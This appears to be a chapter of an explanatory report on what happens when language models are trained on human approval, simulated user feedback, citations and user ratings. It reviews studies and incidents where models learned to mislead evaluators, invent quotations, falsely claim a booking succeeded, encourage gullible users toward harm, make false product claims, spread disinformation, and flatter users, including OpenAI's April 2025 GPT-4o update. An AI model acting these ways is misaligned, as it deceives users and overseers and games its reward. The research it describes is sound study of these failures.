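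This evidence comes from the parties, who may have wanted to blame Facebook for their tone. But if producers do adapt this way, the Twitter audit understates the effect of engagement-based ranking, because the angrier tweets would also appear in the chronological list it used as a baseline.

### People can't reward what they can't check

Even a considered judgement is limited by what people can see and understand. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) cites a case in which evaluators watched videos of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. When the hand was only in front of the ball, they sometimes thought it had succeeded and gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour.

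Text offers many more ways to look right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with real evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model with rewards that come from human judgements, normally through a reward model. The study's models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even then, and the results are now mainly of historical interest. But the study is unusual because the researchers knew the correct answers and could compare them with what people believed.

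In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on human evaluations of such arguments and the other on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote short computer programs. The reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

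The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program. They received more money for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong judgements, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
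|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training raised human approval in all three cases but barely changed how often the outputs were correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance.

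Wen and colleagues found that before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more plausible. The model's programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests. In one example, the trained model's incorrect program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program was also incorrect, and it passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

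The researchers ruled out some other explanations. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on outputs from the trained model, so they had not become careless. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after training, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people cannot account for the result. When the researchers rewarded the models for true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests the damage came from the imperfect reward and not from reinforcement learning itself.

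However, the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words, and nobody can carefully read that much in three minutes. People with much more time would probably have caught more of the errors. But most traces come from people in a hurry, and a reader who presses a thumbs-up button has often spent less than three minutes on the answer.

Later experiments have measured what happens after somebody acts on an answer. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants with a large language model playing the customer. The assistant could see a table of product features, but the customer had to ask about them. The customer scored 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable option.

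When customers rated the assistant immediately after the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction while their true score fell below zero, meaning the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one conversation, the trained assistant claimed that two products had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. When the researchers showed customers a simulated outcome of the purchase before asking for a rating, the true score rose. They report that this also improved outcomes and satisfaction for real participants in an online study.

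The timing of a trace therefore matters. A thumbs-up records what the reader expects from a summary, but a citation in a published review comes after weeks in which someone might have noticed an error. Such citations are rarer and slower to arrive, which makes them less convenient for training.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined how the same kind of training affected honesty. They controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest of three products and counted how often it claimed this product had the feature the customer wanted.

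| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated what the model treated as true by giving it a multiple-choice question and reading the probability it assigned to each answer. These estimates changed much less than the model's claims. The training had apparently left most of the model's information intact but weakened the connection between that information and its statements. Both studies used simulated customers and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently.

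Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't remove the difficulty. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, a model trained against a judge with no reference answer can also learn to make wrong answers more convincing but no more accurate. Giving human evaluators an AI assistant has had mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) notes that CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' outputs, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone.

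### Predictions that change what people do

So far we have assumed that training does not change the people who supply the trace. But a system that many people use can also affect their behaviour, and its measurements then partly reflect its own influence.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a mathematical treatment of this. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome that it is meant to predict. In symbols, θ stands for a model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from putting that model into use. The performative risk of the model is its expected error on its own data:

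Risk(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

Here ℓ measures the error on a single case Z. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D stays the same whatever θ is. When it doesn't, developers usually collect new data and retrain the model repeatedly. If this process converges, it reaches a performatively stable point, where the model is the best one for the data that results from its use.

Suppose the company displays, beside each summary, the predicted percentage of readers who will cite it. If the display shows 0%, 30% of readers cite the summary, and each extra 10 points in the prediction persuades another 5% of all readers to cite it. The company starts by displaying 0% and observes 30%. It then displays 30% and observes 45%, and when it displays 45% it observes 52.5%. The prediction settles at 60%, where it matches what readers do. The company might see this perfect calibration as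 a success, although the display has doubled the citation rate and the summary hasn't improved.

A stable point need not have the lowest error. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) explains that the theory also defines a performatively optimal point, which has the lowest risk (expected error) once each model's effect on the data is taken into account. Its risk is never higher than a stable point's. In the example, suppose each reader counts as 1 for citing the summary and 0 for not citing it, and error is the squared difference from the prediction. Displaying 60% gives an expected error of 0.24. If the company instead displays 100%, the prediction is exactly right for 80% of readers and completely wrong for 20%, so the expected error falls to 0.20. The 100% display is less honest, but its error is lower because it makes readers more predictable.

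Repeated retraining doesn't optimise for this kind of gain, since each round takes the latest data as given. It can still go wrong if the model's influence is strong. In the example, if each extra 10 points persuaded more than 10% of readers, the predictions would move towards an extreme instead of settling. Perdomo and colleagues established conditions under which retraining converges, including a limit on the model's influence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, has since relaxed that limit. He proves that suitably constrained retraining converges towards the part of the signal that the model does not affect, provided there is one, even if the model's influence is very large in comparison. This is encouraging for prediction but less so for quality, because a stable signal in people's clicks might be a stable liking for misleading headlines.

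The problem is worse if training does reward a system for changing people. Krueger and colleagues, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), consider a recommendation system whose developers measure how accurately it predicts clicks. The developers intend the system to improve by learning more about its users, but it can also improve by changing the users, or changing which people use the service, until their clicks are easier to predict. The paper calls this auto-induced distributional shift, meaning a change in the data caused by the algorithm itself.

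An incentive to change users' behaviour is "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive weren't there. A change in the training method can expose it. For example, if the system is scored on each prediction immediately, it gains nothing from altering what a user will click on next month. But if developers compare whole versions of the system over several months and keep the most accurate one, a version that makes its users more predictable has an advantage, even though nobody intended it. Some designs try to remove the incentive without listing every way a system might manipulate people.

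### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a chatbot learns when a thumbs-up is the reward (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave feedback, and the researchers retrained the chatbot on it after each round of conversations.

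They used four situations. In the first, users told the chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, and approved if it encouraged them, so it learned to do that. In the second, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with software that returned an error the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. In the fourth, it learned to agree even more strongly with users' political opinions, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds, and Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar ones.

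Realistically, not every user would reward such answers, so the researchers repeated the first situation with only 2% of users doing so. The background information for these users described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else sensible advice. The effect did not depend on explicitly describing the users as gullible.

A small calculation shows why a minority is enough. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouraging them raises their chance of giving a thumbs-up from 40% to 90%, while encouraging anyone else lowers it from 70% to 20%. Average approval is 69.4% if the chatbot encourages nobody, 21.4% if it encourages everybody, and 70.4% if it encourages only the vulnerable users. The last policy has the highest reward, and a developer who looks at the average would see an improvement of one percentage point over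 encouraging nobody.

Traces are riskier than requested judgements in that they can let a model target individual users. A model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will score its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But a user's messages contain clues about that user, which the model can use either to personalise its help or to choose tricks that are likely to work on them.

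The obvious safeguards helped only partly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but much of the harmful behaviour remained even when these made up 75% of the data. They also used a second model to discard harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no difference between the harmful models and the original one, and showed none at all in the version where 2% of users were vulnerable.

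The main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers built the exploitable feedback into the simulated users. The results show what training does if such users exist, but not how common they are or how real people would respond. The researchers call the third situation unrealistic, because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience. Testing it on real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult. The closest known case in a real product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew because it flattered users too much.

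*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) extended the idea to competition between systems. The researchers had models write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who each said which message they preferred and why. The researchers then trained the model on the messages the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,024 new items for each task, and used GPT-4o to detect harmful content.

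Harmful content increased in nine out of ten comparisons, but the absolute rates were less uniform. The table shows some of the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the untrained one.

| Model and task | Gain in wins (points) | Harmful content measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
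| Qwen, sales | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, elections | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled (up 188.6%), which was the largest relative increase. The 14% relative increase in deception for Llama's sales pitches amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell, even though the posts became more popular. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with the 14% increase in deception, but the first figure comes from the simpler training method and the second from text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in harmful content. The general pattern still holds after these corrections, but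 the paired figures don't show how much honesty is lost for a given gain in success.

El and Zou checked one result with real people. In 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), participants said that Llama's trained sales pitch would make them more likely to buy the product. So the training produced something that appeals to people and not only to GPT-4o-mini. However, the participants only stated an intention, and El and Zou did not run a similar check for elections or social media.

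Simulated users may also respond differently over a longer conversation. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared chatbots' conversations with real people to their conversations with models playing the person. With real people, more flattery from either side led to more from the other. Simulated users flattered the chatbot more than real people did from the start, but when they increased their flattery, the chatbot reduced its own. Experiments with simulated users could therefore overestimate how easily people give approval in a single exchange, but underestimate how much a real user and a chatbot can increase each other's flattery over many exchanges.

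## What happens when citations become a target?

A citation shows that one author thought another's work worth mentioning. The author may have built on a result, borrowed a method, needed a standard reference for a familiar claim, or wanted to correct a mistake. A citation count adds all of these together. Counts also vary for reasons that have little to do with quality. Large fields produce more citations than small ones, older papers have had longer to collect them, and work that is ahead of its time may go unnoticed for years. Comparing papers of the same age and field corrects for some of this, but not for the effects of fame, fashion and authors copying each other's reference lists.

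Even self-citation is hard to interpret. Researchers have ordinary reasons to cite themselves, such as building on their earlier results. But according to *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, specialists in citation statistics have long worried that self-citations inflate measures of impact and have debated whether to exclude them. Italy counted self-citations when it made citations a condition of promotion.

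### Citation thresholds in Italy

A 2010 Italian law required anyone seeking a university post as an associate or full professor to hold a national qualification. In the sciences and engineering, the rules used three numbers: journal articles, citations and the h-index, which is the largest number h such that h of a researcher's papers have at least h citations each. Candidates normally had to exceed a threshold on two of the three before a committee of five referees would assess them. The first thresholds were the medians for people who already held the post. Self-citations counted, so researchers could raise their citation count and h-index by citing their own papers.

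Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for signs that these rules had changed how Italians cite. Checking individuals would miss citation clubs, whose members cite each other and keep their own self-citation rates normal. The researchers therefore worked at the level of whole countries. They defined a country's inwardness as the percentage of citations to its papers that come from papers with at least one author from the same country:

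Inwardness = (citations from the same country ÷ all citations) × 100

They calculated this for eleven countries, using papers published between 2000 and 2016. The table shows the rise in inwardness, in percentage points, for some of these countries.

| Country | 2000 to 2008 | 2008 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.82 | 8.29 |
| Germany | 1.69 | 5.47 |
| United Kingdom | 1.45 | 4.40 |
| France | 1.57 | 2.68 |
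| United States | 0.14 | 2.87 |
| Average of all eleven | 1.24 | 3.98 |

Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62% in 2000, the sixth highest, to 30.73% in 2016, the second highest. In the later period, Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 research fields.

If Italy had followed the average of the other ten countries after 2008, its inwardness in 2016 would have been about 26%. By a rough calculation, strategic citations would have to make up about 6% of all citations to Italian papers to raise it from there to 30.7%. Even this small share could decide many promotions, because a candidate just below a threshold needs only a few more citations.

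Baccini and colleagues considered two innocent explanations. The first is that Italians began to work more with foreigners. A paper with French and Italian authors counts as domestic for both countries, so international collaboration raises inwardness. But they found no unusual rise in Italian collaboration, and by the end of the period Italy had the lowest rate of international collaboration among the European countries in the study. The second is that Italian researchers narrowed their interests to topics that mainly other Italians study. Baccini and colleagues had no direct evidence against this but found it implausible, since the narrowing would have had to happen in most fields at once, only in Italy, and just as the rules changed.

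A third possibility is that Italians published more. Countries with a large output cite themselves more, because they produce more papers that can cite and be cited. The promotion rules also rewarded the number of articles, so output may have grown in response. This would raise inwardness even if nobody chose references strategically.

The 23 fields include the social sciences and the arts and humanities, where the promotion thresholds counted publications, not citations. Citation thresholds alone would not be expected to put Italy in the lead there. However, the database covers only part of Italian work in these two areas, and Baccini and colleagues advise great caution about both.

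Inwardness began to accelerate around 2010, slightly before the new rules, but the rules could still have contributed to the acceleration. Each year's figure is based on papers published that year and includes citations they received later. If researchers started to cite their recent work more heavily in 2012, the figures for 2009 and 2010 would rise as well.

Strategic citation remains the most likely explanation for at least part of the change. Baccini and colleagues also cite two narrower studies that support it. One found that self-citations rose significantly among scientists who needed to pass the thresholds, and the other found that self-citations by Italian engineers peaked around the second round of qualifications in 2013. Italian citation counts therefore probably became a less reliable guide to what other researchers thought of the work, though none of this shows that Italian research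 got worse.

The Italian system had two common safeguards: several indicators and expert review. The Leiden Manifesto, a 2015 statement on research metrics, recommends using several indicators. Baccini and colleagues conclude that neither safeguard prevented strategic behaviour. That conclusion is fair for the indicators, since one self-citation could raise two of them. The Italian case is a weaker test of expert review, because the committee normally saw only candidates who had already passed the thresholds and could not approve the others.

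Someone with money can also try to buy citations. Suppose a candidate who is 50 citations short pays a broker to place that many in papers by authors abroad. The candidate's self-citation rate and Italy's inwardness would both fall, so both measures would appear to improve. If the service behind a public author profile counts references in any document it finds online, an author could also raise their count by uploading documents written only to cite their work. Excluding self-citations would not prevent authors from buying citations or uploading such documents.

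### Training an AI system on citations

In Italy, judging people by their citations led to strategic citation as a side effect. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made citations a training target in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. Their method, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback, aims to teach a model "scientific taste", meaning the ability to recognise and propose ideas that will have a long-term impact.

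Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it can be expected to receive. This makes citations the goal rather than a proxy for it, so there is no gap between the two for Goodhart's law to widen. They defend the choice with David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. But a joint verdict is worth less when the judges can see each other's votes, as the song downloads in the artificial music market showed, and researchers can see citation counts.

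The researchers began with 2.1 million papers published up to 2024 on the preprint server arXiv, and paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates. They kept a pair if the gap between the two papers was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the more cited paper's count. This produced 720,341 pairs, about 83% of them in physics, each labelled to show which paper had more citations.

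They then trained a language model, the Scientific Judge, to predict the winner from the titles, abstracts and publication dates. For each pair, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer eight times. Correct answers earned a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0.

Finally, they used a judge to train a second model, the Scientific Thinker, which reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up study, also as a title and abstract. The training used 4,000 papers from January to July 2025. For each paper, the model produced eight proposals, and the judge compared all 28 pairs. Each proposal's reward was the share of its seven comparisons that it won.

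### How good is the judge?

The researchers tested several versions of the judge on 1,000 new pairs of papers with wider citation gaps. They showed it each pair twice, in both orders, and counted it as correct only if it picked the right paper both times. The best version, which had 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing at random each time.

| Test of the 30-billion-parameter model | Before training | After training |
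|---|---|---|
| Main test | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers published in 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores from a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention scores | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. The difference is 11 pairs in 1,000, so it is safer to call the two models equal. The judge improved much more over its starting point, and Tong and colleagues ran checks to rule out simple explanations for that improvement. Accuracy also rose on papers published after the starting model's release, so the model could not have memorised how often they were cited. It rose by 8 to 12 points when both papers in a pair came from the same academic in the same quarter, and when the researchers matched papers closely by topic. The judge is therefore doing more than recognising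 a well-known research group or a popular field.

The peer-review result is the best evidence that the judge learned something about quality from citations. Reviewers score a paper before it has had much time to collect citations, so a model that had learned only how papers become famous should not predict their scores so well. However, the test was fairly easy because the pairs came from the best- and worst-rated tenths of submissions, with a typical gap of about six points on a ten-point scale. The judge also became better at predicting online attention, which the researchers note does not measure scientific quality. It may have learned a mixture of quality and appeal, and these tests cannot separate the two.

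Such a judge is imperfect but could still help sort a long reading list. Using it as a reward to train a second model is riskier, because training then pushes that model towards whatever the judge overrates.

### What the 81.5% win rate measures

Tong and colleagues tested the Scientific Thinker on 200 papers. The trained and untrained versions each proposed an idea for every paper, and three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, voted on each pair of ideas. The trained 30-billion-parameter version won 81.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no improvement.

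For comparison, the researchers also trained the same starting model with a different reward model, a language model that had not learned from the citation pairs.

| Reward model | Win rate, papers from January to July 2025 | Win rate, papers from August to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on citations | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Not trained on citations | 73.0% | 70.5% |

Most of the gain appeared without training on citations. In the first column, the untrained reward model accounts for 23 of the 31.5 points above 50%. The citation data added the other 8.5 points, or 17 more wins out of 200. In the second column, it added 12.5 points.

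The 73.0% run also involved citations, because both reward models were asked to pick the more cited of two papers. The untrained one had to answer from general knowledge. The comparison therefore shows what the citation labels added, but not what would happen if a model were optimised directly for good research.

The three models that voted also received this instruction. Their votes were predictions of citations for ideas from another language model, although the researchers describe the result as a comparison of potential impact. Nobody has carried out or cited the ideas. Tong and colleagues report that the three-model vote picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, which is a reasonable check. But real abstracts describe finished work, while the abstracts in the experiment describe experiments that never took place. In one published example, the trained model wrote that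 its proposed method recovers correct answers that were previously out of reach, and the untrained model wrote similar claims about its own proposal. The voters cannot tell a promising method from a confident prediction of success, so training could have raised the win rate by making the invented results more impressive.

This is extremal failure, one of the four mechanisms, because the judge learned from real papers and then had to score fictional ones. The voters may also share the judge's weaknesses. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) notes that language models vary considerably in their reliability as judges from task to task, and that researchers should check them against human annotations.

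Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' real impact, that citations undervalue work whose importance emerges late, and that their controls cannot remove every bias. They suggest carrying out some of the ideas, and recommend that such systems assist human judgement instead of replacing it. The title's claim that AI can learn scientific taste is well supported for predicting citations but untested for proposing research.

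### What happens when somebody carries out the ideas

An earlier experiment shows why this gap matters. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea for a new way of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. The participants spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas and wrote short papers on them, which 58 expert reviewers then scored. Neither the participants nor the reviewers knew where the ideas came from. Other experts had already scored the ideas before anyone carried them out, so the study could compare each idea's scores before and after execution, on a scale of 1 to 10.

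| Measure | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but after execution they scored lower on all four. The study's firmest result is that the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on every measure. The final difference between the two groups is less certain. It was not significant when the researchers counted each idea once. It was significant on most measures when they counted each review separately, but several reviews of one project are not independent evidence.

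Si and colleagues also found what reviewers had missed when they scored the written ideas. Reviewers often assumed that the method would work and scored the idea on that basis. Once there were results, they could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative or cost too much to run. Some proposals also included more work than anyone could complete in three months. One AI idea scored highly partly because it included a study with native speakers of several languages, which the participant replaced with an automatic evaluation. In all, participants replaced human studies in this way for six AI ideas, but excluding those ideas did not change the conclusions.

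The experiment covered a narrow kind of research, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, so the size of the drop may not apply to current systems. But the correlation between scores before and after execution was weak in most cases, and it was moderately negative for the excitement of AI ideas. The score of a written idea is therefore a poor proxy for its score after execution, whichever model produced the idea, and the Scientific Thinker's reward came entirely from the written idea.

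Si and colleagues suggest training a reward model on the outcomes of past experiments, or using the results of new experiments directly as the reward. Either reward would more closely reflect whether an idea works, but would favour research with quick, measurable results.

### How to tell better research from citation bait

Citation bait is work that attracts citations without contributing more knowledge, for example through a memorable name or an exaggerated claim. Waiting to see whether the Scientific Thinker's ideas get cited would not reveal bait, because successful bait also gets cited. A better test would combine the two designs above.

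Researchers would collect ideas for the same papers from four sources: the untrained model, the model trained with the untrained reward model, the model trained with the citation judge, and human experts. An editor who did not know the sources would rewrite each idea in a plain format, remove any claimed results and invented brand names, and keep the method. Other researchers would then carry out randomly assigned ideas with equal budgets. Experts would score the finished work for correctness and usefulness, and an independent team would try to repeat the main result. The table shows how the citation-trained model would compare with the model trained with the untrained reward model under each explanation.

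| Stage | If it proposes better research | If it writes better citation bait |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract, scored for likely citations | Higher | Higher |
| Plain rewritten version, scored by experts | Probably higher | Little or no advantage |
| Finished project, scored by experts | Higher | No advantage, or worse |

Only the first row resembles what Tong and colleagues measured, and both explanations predict the same result there. Testing ideas from several points during training would also help show whether over-optimisation sets in and roughly when to stop training.

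The obstacle is the expert work required. Si and colleagues' 43 projects took experts about 4,400 hours and were still too few to settle which group of ideas was better after execution. Comparing each idea's scores before and after execution, as they did, makes a small sample more informative. AI agents that carry out experiments could further reduce the expert work needed, provided they put the same effort into every idea.

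### Citations inside AI answers

Citations can also become a target when an AI system writes them, because users can reward a search assistant for including references in its answers. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied what users reward in *Search Arena*. On their public website, people asked a question, received answers from two anonymous AI systems with web search, and could vote for the better one. The site collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025.

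The researchers estimated how features of an answer were related to its chance of winning. A positive coefficient means that the answer with more of a feature tended to win. The coefficient was 0.209 for the number of citations and 0.334 for length, so users generally preferred answers with more citations and longer answers.

For about 800 conversations, a language model then compared each claim with the web page cited for it. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as much approval as citations that supported the claim, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 respectively. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

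Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Users may have preferred answers with many references because those answers were also more thorough. Some of the "irrelevant" sources covered a closely related subject or differed only slightly from the claim, so a user would have to read the page carefully to notice the mismatch. Systems that reasoned at length before answering generally performed better than comparable systems without such reasoning, despite citing fewer sources. Still, the results fit the simple explanation that most people see that a reference is there and do not open it.

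If a company used these votes as a reward, its assistant would have little reason to find the right paper for a claim about a migraine drug, because any paper about migraine would bring nearly the same reward and be easier to find.

The alternative is to reward the match between a claim and its source. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, did this for a research assistant with 8 billion parameters. They took some of their training questions from Search Arena, but the reward did not include its users' votes. Instead, a language model breaks each answer into claims and gives each claim two scores. For a claim with references, the support score is 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the cited text supports it fully, partly or not at all. The relevance score is 1 if the text is relevant and 0 if not. A claim without references gets full marks on both if it doesn't need one. If it does,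 its support score is 0. The two scores are combined into one:

Claim score = 2 × support × relevance ÷ (support + relevance)

When both scores are 0, the claim score is 0. The citation reward is 0.6 times the average claim score plus 0.4 times the share of references that point to a text the assistant retrieved.

Suppose an answer about the migraine drug contains four claims. One has full support, one has partial support, one cites an irrelevant paper, and one is common knowledge and has no reference. Their scores are 1, 0.67, 0 and 1, which average 0.67. If all the references are real, the reward is 0.8. Deleting the claim with the irrelevant paper would raise the reward to about 0.93, but the pattern in the Search Arena votes suggests that it might also reduce approval of the answer.

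This reward is much closer to what a reader needs, but it also has gaps. An answer would still receive 0.4 if all its references existed but none supported the claim it was attached to. The checking model processes all the sources for a claim together, so it may miss an irrelevant reference beside a good one. A separate reward for correct formatting also gives credit for including at least one citation, regardless of its content.

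An assistant can also score well by copying retrieved text word for word, since a copied sentence always matches its source. To discourage such tricks, Shao and colleagues had another model compare several answers to each question during training and write new marking criteria, including penalties for bad behaviour it found. This makes the target harder to exploit because the criteria are updated as the assistant's behaviour changes.

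During reinforcement learning, the assistant's score rose from 72.3 to 88.3 on a benchmark for scientific literature questions that includes citation quality. But the citation reward may have contributed little to this gain. The researchers continued the same training run with and without it and got comparable results, and they attribute the improvement mainly to the marking criteria. They also found that training rewards and scores on outside benchmarks usually rose together within a single run, but the runs with the highest rewards did not always score best on those benchmarks.

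Checking whether a source supports a claim also leaves out the quality of the source. An assistant would get full marks for accurately citing a badly designed trial of the migraine drug, or for citing only the trials with favourable results.

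## What happened when AI products were trained on users' approval and edits?

Most of the evidence so far on training with human approval comes from experiments with simulated users or paid evaluators. AI companies have also trained products on traces from their customers. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, Meta used heart emoji, and Cursor, which makes a code editor, used programmers' reactions to the code its models wrote. Much of the public information about these cases comes from the companies. In a fourth case, a software company set an output target for its human engineers, and outside researchers analysed the records.

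### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users complained that the chatbot praised almost anything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It describes a person who jokingly proposed opening a café that would serve soggy cereal. ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential.

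OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

Users' approval influenced the update by two separate routes, through the training reward and through the decision to launch.

### Approval in the reward

OpenAI uses several reward signals in reinforcement learning, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects what the model learns. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

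An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. With the primary signal alone, training favours the honest answer. If user approval makes up more than a third of the total weight, training favours the flattering one, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

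OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the model with the same model trained without the ratings, so it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company similarly found that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

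OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models, so the ratings may have had some influence before April, even though the additional reward signal was new.

OpenAI wrote that user ratings are "often useful" because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it did not conclude that it should keep them out of training. Its reasoning is fair, but it supports using negative ratings more than positive ones. A thumbs-down on a summary of migraine research may lead an engineer to a false claim, whereas a thumbs-up could mean that the summary was accurate or only that it agreed with the reader. OpenAI proposed giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which it would still have to infer from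 some other trace or survey.

### Approval in the launch decision

The reward had produced a sycophantic model, but OpenAI could still have decided not to release it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The company then ran A/B tests with some of its users. Four employees said the standout was a version known internally as HH, because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

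OpenAI's own account is less specific about return visits. It lists ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns" among its A/B test measures. The company says it launched the model because of positive signals from the users who tried it.

Staff had also tried the model themselves, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH had seemed off to the team because it was too eager to keep conversations going and used over-the-top language to validate users. Three employees said the team created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI describes a milder warning, saying that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Both accounts agree that OpenAI favoured the test results over its testers' doubts, a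 decision it later described as "the wrong call".

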